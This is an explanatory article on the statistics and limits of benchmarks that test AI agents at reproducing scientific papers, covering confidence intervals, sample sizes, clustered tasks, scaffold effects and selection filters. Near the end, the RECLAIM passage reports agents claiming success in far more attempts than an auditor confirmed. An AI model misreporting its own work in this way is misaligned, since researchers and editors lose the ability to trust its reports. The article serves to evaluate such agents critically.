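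They recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating all true rates as equally likely. For ten passes out of ten, both have a lower limit of about 72%. The simulations drew their true rates from the same even distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, which gives that method an advantage. But the researchers also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian interval's coverage generally stayed at least as good as the normal approximation's.

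Miller and Bowyer and colleagues disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for thousands of questions, and Miller's examples have between 164 and 9,622 questions. Most reproduction benchmarks are small enough that it matters whether the approximation is used.

The Wilson formula only works for passes and fails. For partial scores, researchers can average each paper's scores and base the standard error on how much those averages differ, but this is also approximate when there are few papers.

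### How many tasks separate 90% from 95%?

Suppose two agents have true rates of 90% and 95%, and researchers test them on separate sets of papers. They want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, known as 80% power, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Miller's sample-size formula then gives the number of tasks per agent:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.05) / 0.05² ≈ 430

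The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks.

By the same formula, 39 tasks per agent are enough to reliably distinguish a true rate of 95% only from rates of about 73% or lower. That still allows large differences to be detected. In the tests by Nadgir and colleagues, GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort passed 37 tasks in Codex CLI and 20 in CORE-Agent. The Wilson intervals, 83% to 99% and 36% to 66%, don't overlap, so the choice of scaffold clearly mattered for this model.

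The top score on a leaderboard also tends to be inflated by luck. Nadgir and colleagues list 20 agents. If all 20 had a true success rate of 95% and their results were independent, there would be a better than 90% chance that at least one would pass all 39 tasks. A reader who saw only that agent's score would overestimate its success rate.

### Two agents on the same papers

When two agents attempt the same tasks, researchers can compare their scores task by task. Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever possible. If the same papers are hard for both agents, an unusually hard set lowers both scores but leaves the difference between them mostly unchanged.

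Pairing two agents' results task by task can reduce the number of tasks needed to detect a difference between them. If an agent with a 95% true success rate fails only on tasks that a 90% agent also fails, about 150 tasks are enough instead of 430. Pairing doesn't reduce the number if the agents' failures are unrelated.

Nadgir and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 in two scaffolds, CORE-Agent and OpenCode. Each scaffold passed 32 of the 39 tasks (82.1%), but their results differed on 12 tasks, so each passed six that the other failed. Of the remaining 27 tasks, both scaffolds passed 26 and failed one.

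Only the 12 disagreements help to show which agent is better. If the agents are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. A split at least as lopsided as 9 to 3 would then happen 14.6% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 10 to 2 would happen 3.9% of the time. For a p-value below 0.05, one agent would therefore need to win at least ten of the 12, a lead of at least eight tasks, or 21 percentage points.

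With the actual split of 6 to 6, an approximate 95% interval for the difference between the scaffolds' true rates runs from 17 percentage points in favour of one to 17 in favour of the other. The even split therefore doesn't show that the scaffolds are equally good.

The comparison also isn't strong evidence that CORE-Agent and OpenCode suit different tasks, though Nadgir and colleagues suggest that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve. If two agents each passed a random 82% of 39 tasks, we would expect them to disagree on 11 or 12. CORE-Agent also had five hours per task while OpenCode had 45 minutes, and only the OpenCode run used the model's extended reasoning. The logs are better evidence of a difference, because across all the models OpenCode failed mostly through timeouts and installation problems, while CORE-Agent more often reported the wrong quantity.

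If two agents get different results on fewer than six tasks, the difference between them can't reach p < 0.05, since even a 5 to 0 split has a p-value of 0.06. CORE-Agent with Opus 4.6 passed all 39 tasks, so it differs significantly only from agents that passed 33 or fewer. GPT-5 in Codex CLI passed 33, which gives a split of 6 to 0 and a p-value of 0.03. The two agents' Wilson intervals overlap, at 91% to 100% and 70% to 93%, so someone who only checked for overlap would miss the difference. Readers can make this comparison only if the researchers publish the result of every task.

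### Several questions about one paper

SocSci-Repro-Bench's 221 tasks come from 54 papers, with two to seven tasks each. If an agent can't install a package that a paper needs, it may fail all of that paper's tasks. The 221 results therefore contain less information than results from 221 separate papers would.

The design effect, a quantity from survey statistics, measures this loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

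Here m is the number of tasks per paper and ρ is the correlation between the results of tasks from the same paper. The correlation is 0 if those results are unrelated, and 1 if an agent always passes or fails a paper's tasks together. Dividing the total number of tasks by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

SocSci-Repro-Bench averages 4.1 tasks per paper. If the correlation between results on tasks from the same paper (ρ) is 0.5, the design effect is about 2.5, and the 221 tasks give about as much information as 87 independent ones. The Wilson interval for Claude Code's 93.4% success rate then widens from 89–96% to 86–97%.

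The value of 0.5 for ρ is an assumption, but the published scores allow a rough check. If task results were unrelated, an agent that passed 93.4% of tasks would get every answer right on about 76% of papers (0.934 to the power 4.1). Claude Code did so on 78.0%, so its errors hardly clustered. Codex passed 62.1% of tasks, which would give about 14% of papers by the same calculation, but it got every answer right on 35.8% because its errors were concentrated in fewer papers. In a simple model with four tasks per paper, ρ is about 0.4 for Codex and below 0.1 for Claude Code. The effective sample size can therefore differ between two agents on the same benchmark.

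Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this correlation in other benchmarks. In GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each grade-school maths problem from a template, it was 0.74 for one small model. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 percentage points when Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when Qiu drew ten problems from each of ten templates. An ordinary 95% interval for the ten-template draws contained the correct score only about half the time.

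In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the typical correlation between tasks from the same repository was only 0.034. Tasks about the same paper often share a script and a software environment, so they are probably more alike than tasks from one large repository.

#### Correcting the error bars

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which use the results to estimate how strongly errors cluster. In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Bowyer and colleagues found that this correction also fails when an evaluation is small. They prefer a Bayesian model that gives each group of questions its own success rate.

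Qiu addresses the same problem by estimating the correlation from earlier results and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. In tests with a single attempt or an average over attempts, these wider intervals contained the correct score 93% to 98% of the time. For 40 programming tasks from two repositories, intervals made by resampling only those repositories contained the correct score 53% of the time, because two repositories provide very little information about how much repositories differ.

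The correction did not work well for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. For the most concentrated draws, the wider intervals contained the correct score only 76% of the time. The same adjustment may not be enough when researchers report an agent's best result from several attempts.

Clustering also limits what detailed rubrics can add. However many requirements each paper has, the effective sample size can't exceed the number of papers divided by ρ. With 20 papers and a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 40. Starace and colleagues argue that counting PaperBench's 20 papers can be misleading, because its rubrics contain thousands of separate requirements. More requirements give a fuller picture of each attempt, but they can't show how the agent would do on a new paper.

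### Running the same papers again

Agents behave differently from run to run, so many researchers run a benchmark several times. The repeated runs measure how consistent an agent is, but not how well its score would carry over to other papers, because every run uses the same papers.

Over three runs of SocSci-Repro-Bench, Claude Code's success rate ranged from 92.6% to 94.5% and Codex's from 58.4% to 65.3%. Alizadeh and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the agents behave consistently. Claude Code's range across runs is less than two points wide, but the interval that allows for a new set of papers is about 11 points wide.

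Pooling repeated runs as if they were separate tasks makes the results look too certain. Both agents handled the ten missing-data tasks correctly in all three runs. Counting each agent's results as 30 out of 30 instead of 10 out of 10 would raise the lower limit of the Wilson interval from 72% to 89%, even though there are still only ten tasks.

The standard errors in PaperBench can mislead in the same way. One agent's average score was 16.1%, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. If that error reflected differences between papers, the 20 papers' scores would have a standard deviation of less than one point, which is implausible for such varied work. The error more likely reflects how closely the agent's three runs agreed.

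#### Why new papers reduce the uncertainty more

Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

variance = (V_papers + V_runs / K) / n

V_papers is how much the agent's chance of success varies from paper to paper, and V_runs is how much its results vary between runs on the same paper. The number of papers is n, and the number of runs on each is K. Extra runs reduce only the score's uncertainty from V_runs, while extra papers reduce the uncertainty from both.

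Suppose papers range evenly from ones the agent always passes to ones it never does. V_papers is then 1/12 and V_runs is 1/6. The table shows the standard deviation of the agent's score:

| Papers | Runs per paper | Total attempts | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 15.8 points |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 11.2 points |
| 20 | unlimited | unlimited | 6.5 points |

Starace and colleagues estimate that one 12-hour attempt with OpenAI's o1 costs about $400, so trying 20 papers once each would cost about $8,000 before grading, the same as trying five papers four times each. Trying 20 papers is better for estimating performance on new papers.

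Repeated runs are still needed to tell whether an agent fails the same tasks every time. An agent that always passes the same 90% of tasks has the same average score as one with a 90% chance of passing each task, but retrying a failed task helps only the second agent. Nadgir and colleagues ran five Codex CLI agents five more times each and found that the agent with the highest average accuracy was also the most consistent. Five agents are too few to establish a general pattern.

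They also found that GPT-5.1's success rate was about 40% higher with version 0.122 of Codex CLI than with version 0.130.0, where it ran fewer commands and wrote much less. Repeated runs can miss this kind of variation, since five runs with either version alone would have looked consistent.

Miller advises against making runs agree by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Consider a model that answers one yes/no question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it will always get the first right and the second wrong, which removes the variation between runs but increases the variation between questions.

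*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), proposes estimating these sources of variation together. The approach also estimates each question's difficulty, which can help identify unusual questions.

### Results that rest on a handful of papers

Dividing a 50-paper benchmark's results by field or programming language leaves very few papers in each group. Alizadeh and colleagues, for example, describe Claude Code's performance on Python as perfect. The table shows how many papers Claude Code reproduced in full, averaged over three runs.

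| Language | Papers | Fully reproduced | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 4 | 4 | 51% to 100% |
| R | 36 | 27 | 59% to 86% |
| Stata | 7 | 5 | 36% to 92% |

The intervals are wide and overlap, so the results can't show that Claude Code is better at Python than at Stata. The researchers call their comparison of languages descriptive. The remaining seven papers use both Python and R, and probably also contribute to the 49 tasks listed under Python, since four papers with at most seven tasks each could supply only 28.

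CORE-Bench OOD has even fewer tasks per field, with ten in engineering, five in physics, two in economics and two in computer science. An agent that passes both economics tasks scores 100% in that field, but the lower limit of the Wilson interval is 34%.

For groups this small, counts are clearer than percentages. Readers can see from "five of seven" that a single paper could change the result substantially, while "71.4%" implies far more precision than seven papers can provide. With a few dozen tasks, it makes sense to report both the count and the percentage, with an interval. Miller also recommends stating how many groups the questions come from, which for SocSci-Repro-Bench means writing "221 tasks from 54 papers".

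#### Choosing the subset before seeing the results

The more ways researchers divide the results, the more likely they are to find a difference by chance. SocSci-Repro-Bench covers four disciplines, 13 topics, five repositories and three programming languages, which makes 25 groups. If researchers tested each group against the rest, no group truly differed, and the tests were independent, there would be a 72% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

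Nadgir and colleagues' results show how easily a pattern can appear. They ran GPT-5.4 with different limits on how many helper agents it could use at the same time:

| Maximum helpers | CORE-Bench OOD | CORE-Bench v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 19 | 37 of 39 |
| 3 | 17 of 19 | 38 of 39 |
| 6 | 16 of 19 | 36 of 39 |
| 9 | 16 of 19 | 38 of 39 |

On OOD, the agent does worse with more helpers, but the whole decline amounts to two tasks. The larger set shows no such trend, so looking only at OOD could be misleading. If researchers decide in advance which groups they will compare, readers can tell a planned test from a pattern noticed afterwards. Unplanned patterns are still worth reporting as ideas to test on new papers.

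The same applies to reduced versions of a benchmark that save money. Developers should choose the list of papers before they know which ones their agent passes, and use the same list for every agent. The list should also draw on as many papers as possible instead of taking more from each one. In Qiu's maths example, going from five to ten problems per template reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%.

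A reduced set can also be biased. When Qiu chose repositories with equal probability, the small ones had too much influence, and scores were three to four points lower than on the full benchmark. Balancing the sample by difficulty removed most of this bias. A reproduction benchmark that kept only its quickest papers could produce scores that are too high, if those papers are also easier.

#### PaperBench's comparison with humans

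In PaperBench's often-quoted comparison, human researchers scored 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%. Both figures come from three of the benchmark's 20 papers.

Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had PhDs in machine learning or were working towards them, and planned to compare their work with o1's on four papers. Three people attempted each paper. After a week, the researchers graded the attempts and let only the best one on each paper continue. The headline result uses human scores after 48 hours of work, so it leaves out one paper on which work stopped after 24 hours.

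The human score is the best of three attempts, whereas o1's is an average over repeated runs. Choosing the best attempt raises a score even if everyone is equally skilled. If attempts on the same paper varied with a standard deviation of ten points, the best of three would be about 8.5 points above the average. That would account for more than half of the 14.8-point gap between the human score and o1's, though PaperBench doesn't report how much the human attempts varied.

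Other conditions also favoured the humans. They worked on papers they felt most confident about, could use AI assistants, and in four attempts had a faster graphics processor than the agent. These choices are reasonable for setting an expert standard, but they make the comparison less direct.

Three papers are also too few for a task-by-task test, since the two-sided p-value would be 0.25 even if the humans did better on all three. The study does show that, on these papers, o1 led early but mostly stopped improving after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day. It can't establish how far human experts would lead on all 20 papers.

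Papers that cite the result can easily leave out this qualification. Alizadeh and colleagues, for example, cite it as 27% for the best agent and 41% for human experts, without mentioning the three papers.

### A test that counts 39 tasks as six

A benchmark is often called saturated when the best agents all score close to the maximum and their scores no longer distinguish them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) propose a formal test in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. The test compares the best agent's score with the fifth best, and counts them as statistically indistinguishable if they differ by less than 1.96 standard errors. Nadgir and colleagues applied this test to CORE-Bench.

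The test replaces the number of tasks with its square root when calculating the standard error. The 39 tasks in CORE-Bench v1.1 therefore count as about 6.2, and the 19 in OOD as about 4.4. Akhtar and colleagues chose this because the 60 benchmarks they studied range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. If the test used the actual numbers, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and would hardly ever count as saturated.

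That may help when ranking very different benchmarks, but it makes the test extremely lenient for a small one. On CORE-Bench v1.1, the best agent passed 39 tasks and the fifth best 38. Under the test, the two would have counted as indistinguishable even if the fifth had passed only 25. In a paired comparison, 39 against 25 is a split of 14 to 0, with a p-value of about 0.0001. On OOD, a score of 11 out of 19 would have counted as indistinguishable from a perfect one.

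Akhtar and colleagues tested their choice to use the square root of the number of questions by using the actual number instead. The benchmarks' order stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation categories. Most moved to a neighbouring category. CORE-Bench v1.1 would move from "high" to "moderate" saturation with the same scores.

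Their definition of saturation also requires scores to be close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the best agents' scores are indistinguishable but further below the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated, because the scores of better agents may separate again later. In practice they use the best observed score as the ceiling, so the test can't reliably distinguish saturation from stagnation.

Nadgir and colleagues are right that 39 tasks are too few to separate an agent that passed 38 from one that passed all 39, since an ordinary paired test leads to the same conclusion. But failing to find a difference doesn't show that the agents are equally good. To show that, researchers have to decide how large a difference would matter, then collect enough results to rule it out. If two agents had true pass rates of 95%, an unpaired test would need about 325 tasks per agent to have an 80% chance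 of showing that they differ by less than five percentage points.

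## What does a high score say about papers outside the benchmark?

An error bar shows how much a score might change with other papers chosen in the same way, but not with papers that the benchmark would have excluded. CORE-Bench uses papers chosen because they are easy to rerun and check, so an agent with a high score may not do as well on a paper that a journal or colleague happens to send.

### What the filters remove

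Siegel and colleagues give ten selection criteria and a reason for each. Two of them restrict the benchmark to publicly accessible papers and to three fields. The other eight also affect how hard the papers are to reproduce:

| Filter | Reason | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| The code runs in under 45 minutes | The team's time and hardware were limited | Long simulations and the training of large models |
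| Results vary little between runs | A person can verify the answer | Unstable analyses, including those whose conclusion depends on the seed |
| The results reproduce on the team's machines | Every task is possible | Papers with broken code or missing data |
| A fairly simple command runs the code | The task is easy to describe in English | Analyses with many manual steps |
| The outputs have clear labels | Questions can refer to them | Disorganised repositories |
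| There is a README file | Most real papers have one | Undocumented code |
| The code is in Python or R | The team can compare languages | Stata, Matlab and everything else |
| The capsule is under 10 GB | The team's resources were limited | Very large datasets |

The choice of Code Ocean matters as much as any filter. Testing one ordinary paper can take a few hours, so Siegel and colleagues used Code Ocean, a site whose capsules are known to run with little effort. Even at the Hard level, where they hide the Dockerfile, the code comes from authors who had prepared it to run on someone else's computer.

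Kohler et al. and Alizadeh et al. also screened their papers for reproducibility. Nguyen et al. criticise this practice because a benchmark of only reproducible papers can't test whether an agent recognises an irreproducible one.

CORE-Bench also asks about only a few outputs per paper. The announcement *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* acknowledges that real reproductions may be harder than the benchmark because of this and the 45-minute limit.

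A preregistered study of 16 psychology papers, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks*, gives an idea of how much the number of results matters. The papers had all passed a human check at the journal *Psychological Science*. Agents had to reproduce 762 targets (groups of values reported together), about 48 per paper. With the papers' original code, GPT-5.5 reproduced 73% of the targets and Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced 70%. Without the code, both reproduced about 40%. Across both agents and both conditions, the rate for individual papers ranged from 30% to 87%.

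These rates suggest that an agent can do well on a few chosen results and still miss many of the others in a paper known to reproduce. They are not directly comparable with CORE-Bench's rates, because the grading differs. Under a stricter tolerance, GPT-5.5's 73% falls to 57%.

### Why a success rate is not a reproducibility rate

A 97% success rate on CORE-Bench would not mean that 97% of published papers are reproducible, because the benchmark accepts only papers whose results can be reproduced. Siegel and colleagues collected 19 earlier studies of papers with available code and data. The studies used different standards, and the share of papers that failed to reproduce ranged from 18% in a small medical sample (3 of 17) to 95% in geoscience (39 of 41).

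To estimate how reproducible a literature is, researchers have to sample papers before they know which ones can be reproduced. Xu and Yang (2026) did this in *Scaling Reproducibility*, drawing eight papers from each of three leading political science journals for every year from 2010 to 2025. Claude then coordinated a workflow that downloaded each paper's files, ran the code and compared the regression coefficients with the printed ones.

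| Stage | Papers left | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 384 | 100% |
| The authors had posted files | 275 | 72% |
| The data were accessible and the code could run | 251 | 65% |
| Every coefficient in the main regression tables matched | 237 | 62% |

The workflow succeeded on 94.4% of the 251 papers it could run, which looks much like a CORE-Bench score, but on only 62% of all the papers sampled. After weighting for the number of papers each journal published each year, Xu and Yang estimate that 67% of the literature is fully reproducible. The figure is 30% for papers published before the journals adopted their transparency policies and 80% for later ones. The main obstacle was missing files, which a better agent can't supply.

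Xu and Yang's 94.4% excludes figures, descriptive tables and simulations. They improved the workflow as new problems came up, so it may do worse in a field where it has never been used. People reviewed the failures but apparently not the passes, and the matching rule could pair a printed 0.03 with an unrelated coefficient that also rounds to 0.03.

Missing steps can matter as much as missing files. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 human teams who examined 64 recent articles. They found that 58% of the articles were fully reproducible from the authors' final dataset, but only 28% were from the raw data. A benchmark that supplies the final dataset leaves out the data cleaning and exclusions that caused many of the failures.

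The share of papers that work also affects how strongly a failure counts against a paper. Suppose an agent reproduces 95% of papers that work and none of the others, and an editor runs it on 100 papers. If 80 of them work, the editor will see about 24 failures, 20 of them on papers that don't work. If 98 work, the editor will see about seven failures, and about five of those will be on papers that do work. A failure is therefore good evidence against a paper in the first case but poor evidence in the second.

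### Nineteen tasks from other fields

Nadgir and colleagues built CORE-Bench OOD to test whether high scores carry over to new fields. They ran 12 agents on it, all in Codex CLI. Each agent solved between 16 and 19 of the 19 tasks, and the average score was 91%, compared with 94% for the same agents on CORE-Bench v1.1. The three-point difference is less than one task out of 19, so these agents did about as well in the new fields.

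The test is narrower than the label "out of distribution" suggests. Only the 15 engineering and physics tasks come from clearly new fields, because CORE-Bench already covered computer science and social science. The team wrote the test's tasks at the same time as the original ones and with the same structure, so an agent still gets working code and answers questions about its output. The results support the claim that skill at rerunning packaged code carries over to engineering and physics, but they don't show that it carries over to week-long simulations or unpackaged code.

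The final selection of tasks probably raised the scores too. The team removed 12 of its first 30 tasks, edited eight and added six. A last round of checks removed five more, leaving 19 unusually clean tasks.

Changing the kind of task affects scores much more than changing the field. GPT-6 Astra is newer and stronger than any model Nadgir and colleagues tested, yet it fully reproduced only 14% of the tasks in PaperBenchX. No agent completely reproduced a PRBench task. Falck and colleagues, who tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on figure tasks, likewise report that both models could still improve a lot.

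### Model, scaffold and version

The scaffold can affect a score as much as the model does. The table compares CORE-Agent with each model developer's own scaffold (Claude Code for the Claude models and Codex CLI for GPT-5.4). The automatic grader produced the scores on the original tasks.

| Model | Tasks | CORE-Agent | Developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | original | 33% | 47% |
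| Claude Opus 4.1 | original | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | original | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | original | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | corrected | 82% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | corrected | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | corrected | 51% | 95% |

No scaffold is best for every model. CORE-Agent gave the highest score on the corrected tasks with Opus 4.6 and the lowest with GPT-5.4. Opus 4.6 scored twice as high as GPT-5.4 when both used CORE-Agent, but GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher when each model used its own developer's scaffold. CORE-Agent also had a much longer time limit.

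The logs show one reason for CORE-Agent's weak results with some models. In 56% of attempts with GPT-5.4, CORE-Agent got its answer by having a vision model read a figure, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. With Opus 4.5, it did so in 62% of attempts, compared with 3% in Claude Code. When CORE-Agent read a figure after the paper's code had run cleanly, 93% of attempts passed, but when it did so after abandoning the code, only about half passed. The CORE-Bench announcement suggests two broader explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weak models and hinder strong ones.

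Opus 4.5's score in CORE-Agent almost doubled between the original and corrected tasks, and removing bad tasks can't explain the whole increase. The agent passed 19 of the 45 original tasks. The corrected set keeps 29 of the original tasks and adds ten new ones, and the agent passed 32. Even if it passed all ten new tasks, it must have passed at least 22 of the 29 old ones, more than the 19 it passed originally. Edited questions, more lenient grading, different settings or luck must account for the rest. The well-known gap between 42% and 78% may therefore partly reflect how the benchmark was run and graded in 2025.

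Even the scaffold's name isn't specific enough, because GPT-5.1's results in two versions of Codex CLI differed by about 40%. GPT-5.1 passed 87% of tasks in the older version, so its score in the newer one was about 62% if the difference is relative, or about 47% if it is in percentage points. Nadgir and colleagues don't specify which they mean. Either way, a user who updated the software would have had a much less capable agent with the same model.

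### Working with a researcher

Most people who use an agent to reproduce a paper can step in when it goes wrong. Nadgir and colleagues studied this kind of use in a small randomised experiment. Over 50 sessions, five evaluators tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, half from machine learning and half from social science. Each evaluator worked on ten papers, five with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI and five without any generative AI. Two or three people attempted each paper, at least one with the agent and at least one without.

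The researchers compared the logarithms of the session times, adjusting for differences between papers and between evaluators. They estimated that sessions without the agent took 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. An approximate 95% interval, calculated from the published standard error, is 1.6 to 2.8. In 19 of the 25 agent sessions, the agent needed no human help after the evaluator started it. In the other six, help ranged from a minor suggestion to complete redirection.

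The agent was also better at getting past obstacles. On 39 occasions, the agent and a person met the same kind of obstacle in the same paper. The agent recovered more fully in 11 cases, the person did in 6, and they did equally well in 22. Evaluators most often found the agent useful for setting up software, which they mentioned in all 25 sessions.

The study has several limits:

- The evaluators were authors of the paper and knew when they were using the agent. They may have wanted it to do well, even without intending to favour it.
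- Nobody had verified the correct results beforehand. The researchers had only the published values, so they measured time and didn't assess correctness.
- Sessions ended after three hours. Five manual sessions reached this limit and no agent session did, so the real difference in time is probably larger.
- The papers were again selected. Their code had to be in Python or R and need less than 45 minutes of computing, and the machine-learning papers had all won awards.

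The selection was less strict than CORE-Bench's, because the researchers didn't require papers to be reproducible. They included two social science papers that earlier human checks had not rated as perfect reproductions. The outcomes were:

| Outcome | Machine learning | Social science | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one attempt matched the published result | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Attempts gave a result, but none matched | 1 | 0 | 1 |
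| No attempt gave a usable result | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each of the 18 matches required only one matching attempt, whether or not the person had used the agent, so the total doesn't measure the agent's success rate. The targets also varied in difficulty, from a regression coefficient to the number of dialogues in a training set. If a value didn't match at first, the instructions were to run the code twice more and check whether the published value fell inside a prediction interval, a test that is lenient towards unstable analyses.

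For one machine-learning paper, no attempt gave a usable result and no agent session reached the time limit, so at least one must have ended early without a result. The study measures how quickly sessions finished, which is not quite the same as how quickly people reproduced papers.

An earlier experiment found no such benefit. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Teams without AI reproduced 94% of results, teams assisted by ChatGPT 91%, and teams that left most of the work to ChatGPT 37%. The experiment was in 2024, so the 37% is out of date. But teams without AI found significantly more major coding errors than the assisted teams, and Nadgir and colleagues didn't test whether this is still true. They acknowledge that people who reproduce a paper by hand may learn things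 about the code and data that they would miss if an agent did the work.

### Agents on papers that nobody had screened

By late 2026, conferences and researchers had used agents on thousands of papers outside benchmarks. The results are much more mixed than the scores on CORE-Bench, partly because the papers are harder and partly because each project counts something different.

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes how the conference STAI-X 2026 used an agent to check 36 accepted papers, with 133 tables and figures, before publishing them. Authors first declared which results their code should reproduce and what might prevent it. The agent's first check succeeded for 48 results and failed for 85, but 68 of the failures required no action from the authors. Private data or an experiment too long for the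 conference's budget can stop a rerun even when the authors have done nothing wrong. Three successful checks still led to a request for clarification or repair. Reviewers raised 20 issues in total and eventually closed them all, although some results remained unverified.

A public event covered far more papers from the machine-learning conference ICML. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced. For 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results. Participants chose their own papers (ICML 2026 Agent Repro, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, 2026), so even this large sample doesn't represent the conference. Failures could also be the participants' mistakes.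 Dong and colleagues mention that the organisers withdrew one claim of an incorrect result because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a workflow on 4,452 replication packages from five journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%). A discrepancy in an appendix is enough for a flag, and the main finding may be unaffected, so the 78% is not the share of economics papers that fail to reproduce.

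Other projects use looser rules. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) counts a main estimate as reproduced if it has the published sign, a p-value of at most 0.10, and a size within 25% of the original. An estimate of 0.40 for a published coefficient of 0.50 could pass under this rule, but Xu and Yang would reject it.

Agents' reports of their own success need checking. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested four agents on 100 machine-learning papers. Of the 400 attempts, the agents claimed success in 128, and an auditor confirmed 73. Where the authors had released no code, the auditor confirmed 13 of 132 attempts. The agents used smaller or cheaper models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so stronger ones might do better.

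The Institute for Replication relied on human teams for its psychology project. *The Replication Engine*, by two of the institute's researchers, Brodeur and Barbarioli, proposes a system in which agents would reproduce computational papers in all fields at publication. Such a system would have to handle the missing files, private data and long experiments that benchmark builders filter out.

### Three claims and what the evidence supports

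High scores on reproduction benchmarks can lead people to make broader claims than the tests support. The table restates three of these claims using results from CORE-Bench v1.1 and from Xu and Yang's sample.

| Claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "AI agents can now reproduce scientific papers." | In tests published in June 2026, several agents correctly answered a few chosen questions about at least 38 of 39 papers. The papers had public Python or R code that was known to work, and most ran quickly. |
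| "Over 95% of papers are reproducible." | Benchmark scores can't show this, because the builders removed papers that don't reproduce. In three leading political science journals, Xu and Yang estimate that 67% of papers from 2010 to 2025 are fully reproducible, counting only regression coefficients. |
| "GPT-5.4 reproduces 95% of papers." | At medium effort, GPT-5.4 passed 37 of 39 selected tasks in Codex CLI 0.122 and 20 of the same 39 in CORE-Agent. |
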